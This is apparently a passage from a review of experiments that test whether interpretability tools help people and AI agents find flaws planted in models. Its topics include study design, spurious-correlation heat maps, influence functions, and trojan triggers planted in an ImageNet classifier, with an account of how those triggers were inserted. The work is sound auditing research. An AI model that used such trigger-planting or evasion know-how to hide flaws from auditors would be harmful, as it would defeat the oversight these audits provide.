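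A hint can also change the comparison between arms. In their last experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues divided 800 people into four groups of about 200, varying whether people saw the two-feature model's weights and whether they received a message pointing out that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the model's inflated predictions, by about 0.35 standard deviations. With the message, there was no significant difference. The researchers think the weights had distracted people from the odd apartment. If everyone had received the message, the study would have missed the harm from showing the weights.

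Analysts' expectations about the proportion of flawed cases can also affect their results. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect a low fraud rate may do worse when half the purchases are fraudulent. Similarly, an auditor who knows that every model has a planted flaw will keep searching until she finds something, so the experimenter should not reveal how many models are sound.

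Blinding means withholding information that could bias somebody's judgement. Experimenters cannot hide a heat map from the person who uses it, and a placebo only partly solves the problem. The fraud analysts rated the quality of the information much lower when the explanations were random or irrelevant, so they evidently noticed a problem. It is easier to blind the person or language model that grades the analysts' reports. The grader should see the report and the description of the planted flaw, with any mention of the tool removed, but should not know which arm the report came from.

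### Time and tokens

A tool that helps analysts find more flaws may not be worth using if it doubles the time they take. In the 2022 fraud experiment, TreeSHAP added 16 seconds to a decision that took 51 seconds with the model's score alone, so an analyst using it would review about 24% fewer purchases in a shift. The score itself saved 28 seconds per decision, mostly because analysts passed fewer purchases to a senior colleague. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted each referral as ten extra minutes, and the score reduced referrals from 5.9% to 2.2% of purchases, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds.

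One fraud analyst found the experiment much less stressful than normal work because there were fewer purchases to review in the time available, and some analysts checked the explanations more carefully than they might have on the job. An experiment without realistic time pressure can overstate how much attention people will pay to a tool.

For AI agents, the budget is usually a number of tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) or tool calls. Suppose an agent finds a flaw in 35% of runs without a tool and 50% with it, but the tool doubles the tokens per run. With the same tokens, the agent could make two attempts without the tool. If the attempts are independent and the scorer accepts either answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.65², or about 58%, which is higher than the 50% with the tool. Giving both arms the same budget, or plotting success against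 budget, avoids crediting the tool with gains that extra tokens alone could produce.

### What counts as success

Ratings of how confident analysts feel or how useful they find the tool are the easiest outcome to collect, but also the least reliable. The fraud analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, but they made no better decisions and referred just as many purchases to senior colleagues. In the first apartment experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the two-feature model with visible weights than in the hidden eight-feature model, but they followed both equally closely. Lincroft and colleagues found that the PatchLens and Transformer Explainer groups rated their own understanding almost identically, at 3.45 and 3.30 out of 5, but answered 57% and 67% of the test questions correctly.

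Scoring a decision, such as whether to deploy a model, is closer to what matters, but the experimenter has to count both kinds of error and decide what each one costs. Amarasinghe and colleagues did this with the retailer's figures. Blocking an honest customer's $100 purchase costs $80 on average, because there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing $300 of future business. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a charge and attracts more fraud. The share of revenue lost is the total of these costs divided by what perfect decisions would have earned.

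Accuracy alone would have been misleading here, because an analyst who approved every purchase would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any arm. The score raised accuracy by about six points, mainly because the analysts blocked fewer honest customers. They caught no more fraud, so the revenue lost hardly changed. The weights are partly guesses. For example, the 50% chance of losing a sale is an assumption, because it could not be estimated from the retailer's data. In an audit, releasing a dangerous model may do far more harm than delaying a sound one, so a study that treats the two errors as equal can favour the wrong tool.

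A study can also ask the analyst to name the flaw, which shows more than her decision to accept or reject the model. She can reject a flawed model for a bad reason, but she is unlikely to report that it favours one clinic's patients unless she has discovered this. The experimenter must decide how many guesses to allow her.

Allowing an analyst ten guesses instead of one can greatly raise the success rate without any improvement in the analysis. If each guess independently has a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An analyst who has a list of 14 possible behaviours and knows nothing about the model would succeed 7% of the time with one guess and 71% of the time with ten different guesses.

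Extra guesses can also hide or exaggerate a tool's effect. If one guess succeeds 35% of the time without the tool and 50% with it, ten independent guesses succeed 98.7% and 99.9% of the time, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to about one. If the rates for one guess are 3% and 6%, ten guesses give 26% and 46%, so the gap grows from 3 points to 20. An analyst on the wrong track tends to stay on it, so real guesses are not independent and the true changes are smaller. Studies can avoid this confusion by reporting the success rate for the first guess alongside the rate for all ten. Somebody also has to investigate every wrong guess, so a tool that puts the right answer first is more useful than one that puts it ninth.

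### How many trials the study needs

Power is the probability that an experiment detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and they call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of independent trials in each arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

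The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a comparison of 35% with 50%, the terms in square brackets add up to 0.2275 + 0.25 = 0.4775, and the squared difference is 0.0225. Each arm therefore needs 7.85 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or about 167 trials.

The number of trials required rises steeply as the difference between arms shrinks. In the earlier example, distinguishing a 20% rate with a sample of outputs from a 50% rate with a sparse autoencoder takes 36 trials per arm, while distinguishing 45% with free questioning from the same 50% takes 1,562. Many researchers have good practical reasons to choose a weak control, but their studies then answer a less useful question.

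The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated runs on one target model are not. Some flaws are easy to find and others are nearly impossible, so runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 if the runs are unrelated and 1 if every run on a model has the same outcome. With *m* runs per model, the effective number of runs is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

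If an experimenter has 56 target models, as many as Sheshadri and colleagues built, and runs an agent 16 times on each model in each arm, that gives 896 runs per arm. Assuming that ρ, the correlation between runs on the same model, is 0.3, we divide 896 by 1 + 15 × 0.3 = 5.5, which gives the equivalent of about 163 independent runs. That is slightly too few to tell 35% from 50%. Running the agent 32 times on each model would double the cost but raise the effective number only to 174, and no number of runs per model could raise it past 56 / 0.3, or about 187. Spending the same money on 112 models with 16 runs each would raise it to about 326.

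This calculation applies when the two arms use different models. If both arms use the same 56 models, an easy model raises both success rates, so part of the correlation cancels out when the arms are compared. More of it cancels if the tool helps by a similar amount on every model. The 56 models also contain only 14 different behaviours, so they give less evidence about new kinds of flaw than 56 unrelated models would.

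A mixed-effects model deals with clustering in the analysis. Lincroft and colleagues gave each participant 13 multiple-choice questions after the session, which produced 793 answers from 61 people. They modelled the log-odds of a correct answer as the sum of a constant, an effect for the tool, an effect for the person and an effect for the question. The person and question effects account for differences in people's knowledge and in question difficulty. The estimate for the tool then applies to people and questions in general, and its uncertainty reflects having only 61 people and 13 questions.

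The PatchLens group answered 7.44 questions correctly on average, and the Transformer Explainer group answered 8.66. The odds ratio was 0.59, so if a Transformer Explainer user had a 67% chance of answering a question correctly, a comparable PatchLens user would have about a 54% chance. The 95% confidence interval was 0.30 to 1.16, which includes 1, the value for no difference. The study had at least 80% power to detect gaps of at least 2.20 questions, but the observed gap was 1.22. Lincroft and colleagues therefore call the comparison inconclusive and do not claim that the tools teach equally well.

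They also checked how far the result depended on their own choices. Putting back six people whom they had excluded, mostly for irregular sign-ups, cut the gap from 1.22 questions to 0.54. Dropping one question cut it to 0.91, because all of that question's answers used a technical term that only Transformer Explainer taught. Such wording can give one arm an advantage that has nothing to do with understanding. (The test measured what people knew about language models, so it gives no direct evidence on whether either tool helps anyone debug one.)

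### AI agents as analysts

Using an AI agent as the analyst solves several of these problems. The agent starts each session with no memory of the last, so it can work in both arms without carry-over. The experimenter can repeat a run as often as the budget allows and keep a complete record of every step. But even a thousand runs of one agent provide little evidence about how another agent would do, just as repeated attempts by one person provide little evidence about other people.

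Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, measured how much the results depend on the agent. They used two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to design statistical models that AI agents could read easily. They then gave a package of ten of the best models to four data-analysis agents. Each agent answered a research question about each of 13 datasets, and a language model, GPT-4o, compared the answers with an expert analysis. The package raised the average score by 72.5% for the weakest agent and by 7.9% for the strongest.

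Agents also react to the wording of a prompt, so a prompt that recommends a new package might improve the work just by encouraging the agent to use interpretable models. Singh and colleagues tested this with two control arms that had the same prompt but recommended an existing package. For the strongest agent, the control prompts accounted for about 2.7 points of the 7.9% gain, but they made almost no difference for the two weakest agents.

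Each agent had nine scores per dataset, from three runs that GPT-4o judged three times each. The average score rose on all 13 datasets for every agent. If the package had no effect, a given agent would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of improving on all 13. This calculation treats each dataset as one observation because its nine scores are not independent, which is often the safest approach when runs are clustered.

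A more serious concern is that the agent may not need the tool, because it may already remember the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on six published case studies of circuits, the sets of components a language model uses to perform a particular task. The agent had to work out what each component does, and another model, GPT-5, checked whether its explanations matched the published ones. The agent appeared competitive with the human researchers. But when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about one well-known circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the components and their functions from memory. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

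The agent's work had given few signs of this. Claude had not mentioned recognising the task, had mostly avoided the published terms, and had still made mistakes. For other circuits that it did not claim to know, it could often guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

To find out whether the agent was using the evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the output of its tools. They shuffled each experimental result at random and mixed it with the real one:

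result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

At α = 0 the agent receives the real data, and at α = 1 it receives only noise. If it answered purely from memory, its accuracy would be the same at every level. Accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so the agent relied on the evidence. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that the agent was filling gaps from memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

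To see how a pattern could survive, suppose that a real result gives the correct name a probability of 0.9 and the shuffled version gives 0.9 to an unrelated word. At α = 0.6, the correct name keeps 0.36 and the unrelated word gets 0.54. Over ten prompts, the unrelated word keeps changing while the correct name keeps appearing, so a careful analyst could still pick it out. The test therefore shows that an agent depends on its tools, but not exactly how much. Haklay and colleagues ran the test on only one circuit.

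An uplift study can include a placebo arm, in which the agent receives the same instructions but shuffled tool outputs. If the agent finds the flaw as often with shuffled outputs as with real ones, the tool's real outputs did not help. Planting a new flaw reduces the risk that the agent has memorised the answer, because no published text describes it. That protection weakens once the experimenters release the models and their answers, since later agents may train on them.

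Planting a flaw also avoids relying on published answers, which can be wrong. One component in the circuit studies had the label "previous-token head", meaning that it mainly attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, and when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported what it saw would have lost marks for disagreeing with the label.

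More freedom to experiment did not produce better scores either. Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a one-shot version, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered in a single pass. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component and often designed sensible tests of its own hypotheses, but its explanations matched the published ones about as well as the one-shot version's did. Results varied substantially from run to run, so the researchers averaged 15 groupings of the components for each circuit. Comparing a single run of each version could easily have produced a clear winner by chance.

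## Finding spurious correlations with explanations

Explanations seem well suited to finding spurious correlations, because a heat map shows which part of an image affected a model's answer. A 2016 experiment gave encouraging results, but later experiments that added control groups and analysts who did not know what to look for gave weaker ones.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier. They used 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a simple one that used features from Google's Inception image network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

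The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the students' answers and decided by majority vote whether each student had mentioned the snow or background.

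Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The explanations probably helped, but it is hard to tell how much. The study had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and being asked the same question again can prompt people to think harder. Both of the classifier's mistakes suggested that it was relying on the snow, which nearly half of the students had noticed before seeing any explanations. The students also did not rate a sound classifier for comparison.

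A larger experiment in the same paper compared a worse classifier with a better one. Ribeiro and colleagues trained both to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The posts contain headers and authors' names that give away the newsgroup but don't help classify other texts. The worse classifier, trained on the original posts, was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of a new set of web pages about religion. The better one, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading features, was right on 88.6% of the held-out posts and 69.0% of the web pages. Choosing by held-out accuracy would therefore have favored the worse classifier.

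Crowd workers saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. Each condition had 100 workers, who each read at most six documents with at most six highlighted words per document. Workers generally chose well with every explanation method, and did better with LIME than with a simpler method that removes words until the prediction changes. No group saw the documents without explanations, although Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people missed the problems in this dataset even after seeing many of a classifier's mistakes. Choosing between two classifiers is also easier than judging one, because people can compare the two and notice that something is odd.

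How the researchers chose the six documents made a large difference. In one condition they chose at random. In the other they used an algorithm called submodular pick, which looks for a small set of explanations that together cover the features the model uses most. If *W*<sub>ij</sub> is the weight of feature *j* in the explanation of example *i*, the importance of the feature is

*I*<sub>j</sub> = √(Σ<sub>i</sub> |*W*<sub>ij</sub>|).

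At each step, the algorithm adds the example whose features not yet covered have the highest total importance. Workers chose the better classifier much more often with these examples than with random ones.

This could help the engineer from the first section, whose network relies on a tag that appears on 2% of knee X-rays. Suppose she has 1,000 X-rays, and each explanation gives a weight of 1 to the knee joint in 980 of them and to the tag in the other 20. The joint's importance is √980, or about 31.3, and the tag's is √20, or about 4.5. The algorithm picks a joint image first. Another joint image would add nothing, so it picks a tagged image next. Two random images would include a tagged one only about 4% of the time. Real explanations are noisier, and many minor features would compete with the tag. LIME also explains each image in terms of its own patches, so the images have no shared features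 whose weights could be added up. Ribeiro and colleagues left the image version to future work.

### A planted background and 54 testers

A heat map can highlight a planted signal and still not lead anyone to reject the model. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested separately whether heat maps highlight the signal and whether people then reject the model. The first test used the network that had learned to recognise birds by their sky background and dogs by their bamboo forest. They ran 15 feature attribution methods on 190 images and compared each heat map with a reference mask, using an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. A random map scored almost 0.

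Adebayo and colleagues used two reference masks. The strict mask gives all the relevance to the background. The relaxed mask multiplies the strict one by the heat map the method produces for the same background without the animal. Scores against the relaxed mask ranged from 0.78 for a form of SHAP to 0.98 for VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when random noise is added to the image. They concluded that the methods identify the background.

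However, the relaxed mask partly compares a method with itself. A high score shows that adding an animal barely changes the heat map. We should expect this if the network ignores the animal, but it could also happen if the map is nearly blank. Against the strict mask, 13 of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, which is moderate similarity. VarGrad scored 0.075, and a squared version of SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image) scored 0.063. Most of the methods therefore highlighted the background, but the range of 0.78 to 0.98 overstates their accuracy.

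For the second step, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom had some experience of machine learning. They acted as quality-assurance testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The classifiers recognised ten breeds of dog. In the flawed version, each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and blue sky for chihuahuas. The testers saw photographs with the model's answers and heat maps, and rated how ready the model was to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

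| Heat map | Sound model: median (mean) | Model that relies on backgrounds: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

The testers also rated a model trained on random labels, a model with a damaged last layer, and a sound model applied to unfamiliar breeds. They rejected these more firmly than the model that relied on backgrounds, but mainly because the predicted breeds were visibly wrong. The model that relied on backgrounds got its test photographs right because they had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so it was the only flawed model for which the testers needed the heat maps. Most testers said the maps did not highlight the part of the image they had expected, yet some still recommended the model.

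Adebayo and colleagues describe the testers as uncertain, which is fair for the group as a whole, but the result depended heavily on the type of heat map. With the gradient and SmoothGrad, testers rated the flawed model an average of 1.5 and 1.8 points below the sound one. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the flawed model slightly higher. The heat maps may not explain even the larger gaps, because no group rated the models without them, and a tester could have noticed from the photographs alone that every beagle was in a canyon.

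### Three measures for a planted signal

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues focused on analysts who do not know which signal to look for. They compared flawed models with normal ones, after confirming with the spurious score which models relied on a planted signal. Write *E*(*f*, *x*) for the heat map that a method produces for model *f* and image *x*, and *S* for the similarity of two maps. The ideal map, *G*, marks only the planted signal. The three measures are:

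- **Known-signal detection**, *S*(*E*(flawed model, image with signal), *G*). A high score means that the heat map highlights the signal when the analyst looks at an image that contains it.
- **Cause for concern**, *S*(*E*(flawed model, image without signal), *E*(normal model, same image)). This represents an analyst who has only ordinary images. A high score is bad, because the flawed model's maps then look like a normal model's and give her no reason to worry.
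- **False alarm**, *S*(*E*(normal model, image with signal), *E*(flawed model, same image)). A high score is bad, because the method then produces similar maps whether or not the model relies on the signal. A variant compares the normal model's map with *G* instead.

The table gives the scores for the X-rays of children's hands, where the planted signal was either a hospital tag or a blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient that keeps only positive values as it works back through the network.

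| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm, against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
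| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image. But the normal model, which ignores the tag, also produced maps that resembled the ideal one. With the plain gradient, the flawed model's maps scored 0.65 for similarity to the ideal map and the normal model's scored 0.56. On the dog photographs, the normal model's maps scored higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71 for the flawed model's. A highlighted tag is therefore only weak evidence that the model relies on it. Guided Backpropagation had the highest scores for both detection and false alarms, so it may highlight sharp, high-contrast objects such as printed letters whether or not the model uses them.

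None of the methods detected the blur reliably, even when the researchers knew it was there. Detection was best on the dog photographs, but the scores there were only 0.29 to 0.35. This may be because a heat map shows where the important pixels are but not which property of them matters. If a map highlighted the whole background, the analyst would have to guess whether the model was responding to blur, brightness or something else.

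The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. For the tag, three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity, so the flawed model's maps of ordinary images did differ from the normal model's. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods give no warning of an unknown signal. That seems right in practice, because an analyst usually has only one model and cannot compare its maps with a sound model's. Two sound models trained from different random starting points might also produce different maps. The table has no score for such a pair, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the flaw.

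### Why not knowing the signal changes the task

An analyst who suspects the tag can choose images that contain it, generate heat maps for the class associated with it, and check whether they highlight the tag. Without that suspicion, the analyst has nothing to guide the choice of images, classes and concepts, and a poor choice can hide the flaw even if the method works perfectly.

Concept methods can falsely reassure an analyst who has not thought to test for the spurious signal. For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues gave TCAV two kinds of concepts, the parts of the hand that a radiologist inspects, such as the finger joints and the wrist, and the signals they had planted, which were a hospital tag, stripes and blur. When they tested for the tag or the stripes directly, TCAV showed that the flawed models relied on them, and it was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps. It failed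 for the blur. When they compared only the scores for the parts of the hand, a statistical test could not distinguish flawed models from normal ones.

Training-point ranking has a similar weakness, because the analyst can notice a flawed model's reliance on the tag only if she picks a test image that has one. The most influential training images then tend to have tags too. Researchers often score these rankings by the share of the most influential training images that belong to the same class as the test image, and they usually regard a high share as a good sign. But relying on the tag raised the share, because every tagged training image belonged to the pre-puberty class. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this could give an analyst false confidence in a flawed model.

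Methods that find their own concepts might avoid the problem. Adebayo and colleagues tried one, ACE, which cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tested and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

An analyst who already suspects the tag may not need an explanation, because she can measure the tag's spurious score, which is more conclusive than a heat map. Explanations would therefore be most useful for suggesting what to test, and these methods did worst at that.

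### Two hundred people, with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues used the 200-person study of dog-breed classifiers to test whether the same problem affects people. They randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, the model's predictions alone. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, again from 1 to 5. The table shows the median ratings, with asterisks marking statistically significant differences from the control.

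| What participants saw | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: flawed model | Warned: normal model | Warned: flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |

People who had not been warned rated the flawed model 3 with each of the three types of explanation and 4 without one. All three differences were significant, so the explanations had some effect, but people did not clearly reject the model, since 3 is the middle of the scale.

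Without a warning, people who saw only predictions rated both the normal and the flawed model 4, so predictions alone did not help them tell the models apart. People who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the normal model 4 and the flawed one 3. People who saw influential training images rated both models 3, which suggests that the images made them more doubtful of both models without helping them spot the flaw.

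How much a drop from 4 to 3 matters depends on how an organisation uses the ratings. If it deploys a model when most reviewers give it a 4 or 5, SmoothGrad or TCAV could change the decision, because a median of 4 means that at least half of the reviewers would approve the flawed model and a median of 3 means that at least half would not. But a reviewer who gives a 3 may not have found anything specific, and the ratings don't show how many participants could have named the signal. The paper's summary calls the methods "ineffective" when the signal is unknown, which is somewhat stronger than these ratings support.

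The warning had mixed effects. Only TCAV users who had been warned gave the flawed model a median rating of 2, perhaps because TCAV tests a named concept directly, so its users can make the best use of a hint. The warning also lowered the normal model's median rating from 4 to 3 among TCAV users and in the control group. Oddly, warned people who saw only predictions rated the flawed model higher than the normal one. This may be chance, since one or two people can sometimes move a median by a whole point.

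### Planted triggers in image classifiers

Heat maps, TCAV and influence functions all depend on data that the analyst already has. If her images don't include the tag, she cannot find it with these methods. Feature synthesis methods try to avoid this problem by generating images from scratch that push a model towards a chosen answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether such images help people identify the triggers of trojans, which are planted flaws that make a model give an unexpected output when the input contains a specific feature.

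They planted 12 trojans in a network trained on ImageNet, using three types of trigger:

- Patches, such as a smiley emoji, which they pasted onto 1 in every 3,000 training images.
- Styles, such as a jaguar pattern, which they applied to whole images at the same rate.
- Natural objects, such as a fork. They changed the labels of photographs that already contained the object, so that the network would call any picture with a fork a cicada.

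When Casper and colleagues added the patches and styles to new images, the network gave the planted answer 82% to 100% of the time. The natural objects produced it only 31% to 43% of the time. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

They first scored 16 feature attribution methods without human participants. They gave each method images that contained a trigger patch and measured the correlation between the method's heat map and the patch's true position. For comparison, they ran a simple edge detector, which marks outlines in an image and doesn't use the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME, beat it on average by modest amounts. These methods had an easier task than a real analyst would, because somebody had already found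 the images with the patch.

Casper and colleagues then tested nine feature synthesis methods with 1,000 people. They showed ten synthetic images for each trojan and asked people to choose the trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people saw the images from each method, and another 100 saw the images from all nine methods together. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No single method let people identify the triggers more than half the time. The most successful ones used an image generator to make patches that fool the network wherever they appear in a picture, or searched for natural photographs that affect the network similarly to those patches. The group that saw images from all nine methods did best overall, but not by a statistically significant margin. None of the methods worked for the style triggers.

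Even a score of 50% would overstate how many people recognised the trigger. If everyone else guessed at random among the eight options, the share who recognised it would be (0.5 − 0.125) / 0.875, or about 43%. A real analyst would have no list of options to choose from. The researchers also generated the images for the class they knew was affected, whereas an analyst auditing a network with 1,000 classes would first have to find that class. Casper and colleagues add that planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so real bugs may be harder to find. But they also note that failing a test with only 12 trojans and multiple-choice questions is not strong proof that a tool is useless.

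The benchmark led to a competition the following year. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that the entries set a new record, but that helping people identify trojans reliably is still hard. The third-placed entry, *TextCAVs* (2024), also identified all four trojans that the organisers had kept secret. It tests concepts written as text, so the analyst doesn't need to collect example images, and a language model can propose hundreds of candidates. The method therefore relies less than TCAV on the analyst's own ideas. However, the tool's developers identified the trojans themselves, and there was no comparison with equally skilled people who lacked the tool.

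### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have extended these experiments to sound and text. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added a cough to recordings used to train a speech emotion classifier. An explanation method that scored the importance of each moment in a recording located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. The researchers conclude that such explanations would reveal the problem to a developer who did not know about it. But they ran the method on recordings that contained the cough, and a classifier trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some importance. The success with a known signal and the possible false alarm both match what Adebayo and colleagues found with images.

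Some newer tools look for patterns across many explanations, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the spurious signal or choose the right example. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extract the parts of each recording that explain a classifier's answer and have several audio-language models describe them in words. Another language model then lists the recurring concepts. On datasets with correlations the researchers controlled, the method reliably revealed shortcuts such as using laughter to predict applause. A person still has to read the list and judge which concepts are spurious. That is probably easier than searching through individual heat maps, but it needs to be tested separately with people.

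Other tools check a suspected shortcut automatically. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, takes a text feature and the label it tends to accompany, then examines training examples that contain the feature but have a different correct label. If the model relies on the feature, it should wrongly predict the associated label more often for these examples than for examples without the feature.

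Suppose a director's name is common in positive film reviews. Among negative reviews, the model labels as positive 60 of the 200 that contain the name (30%) and 200 of the 2,000 that don't (10%). The standard error of the difference is about 0.024, so the gap of 0.20 is more than eight standard errors. The name therefore passes to the next stage, where the method generates altered texts to check whether it causes the predictions.

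This screening needs counterexamples, such as negative reviews that mention the director. If every review with the name were positive, there would be nothing to compare, so the method could miss shortcuts that always match the label. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that groups of examples without the shortcut are often small.

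Explanations can also make people more willing to accept a flawed model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an online experiment that randomly assigned participants to explanations of a model that discriminated by race or gender. The explanations had one of three levels of persuasive decoration, which the researchers call trust junk, and the decoration increased support for the model. In the study of 200 people, explanations generally made participants more cautious about the flawed model, so the way a tool presents its results may matter as much as the information it contains.

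None of these newer studies repeats the most informative part of the 2022 design, in which people who have not been warned judge flawed and normal models with and without a tool. The finding that heat maps, concept scores and influential training images give such people only limited help therefore still stands for image classifiers, but it has not been confirmed on newer models. It is also weak evidence about tools that list candidate shortcuts automatically. Those tools address the main weakness of the older methods, but none of the newer studies measured how many more flaws people find with them.

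## Finding label errors, damaged weights and the source of a faulty output

A heat map can highlight the input feature behind a spurious correlation. A wrong label, a damaged layer or a few harmful training examples may leave no signal in the input, so an analyst needs another way to find the responsible example, layer or internal feature.

### Heat maps and wrong labels

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps on the bird and dog photographs with 10% of the labels flipped. They made two maps of the same training image, one from a network trained on it with the right label and one from a network trained on it with the wrong label. If a method reveals label errors, the two maps should differ. With every method they tried, the maps looked much alike, scoring 0.73 to 0.99 on the index of visual similarity.

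Both networks will probably respond to the dog in a photograph, whichever label the photograph has. The mistake is in the pairing of image and label, but the map covers only the image. With two classes, some methods also cannot show which class the network favours. If a network gives "dog" a probability of *p*, it gives "bird" 1 − *p*, so any pixel change that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The plain gradient map shows only the size of the change in probability, so it is identical for both classes.

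An analyst who sees a photograph next to its label can usually spot a labeling error without a map, but it is harder to decide which of the 8,600 training images to look at first.

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ranked training examples with a technique from robust statistics. Let θ be the trained model's parameters and *L*(*z*, θ) its loss on an example *z*. Training ideally stops where the average loss has zero slope. Increasing the weight of *z* by a small ε adds a slope of ε∇*L*(*z*, θ), and the parameters move by Δ until the slope of the average loss cancels it. For a small move, that slope is *H*Δ, where the Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Therefore *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ) = 0, which gives Δ = −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ).

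To get the effect on a test case, multiply the move by the slope of the loss on that case. Per unit of ε, the influence is

*I*(*z*, *z*<sub>test</sub>) = −∇*L*(*z*<sub>test</sub>, θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ).

Removing *z* from a training set of *n* examples is the same as setting ε to −1/*n*, so it changes the test loss by about −*I*/*n*.

Koh and Liang used this formula to trace a faulty output to its source. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, three had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the retrained model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, they calculated the influence of every training patient. The four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times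 as influential as the next patient on the list. Reading the model's coefficients did not identify the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child.

Koh and Liang planted this flaw and used a sensible control, but they did the search themselves and knew what they had planted. An analyst would also have to notice a misclassified child before asking which patients were responsible for the error.

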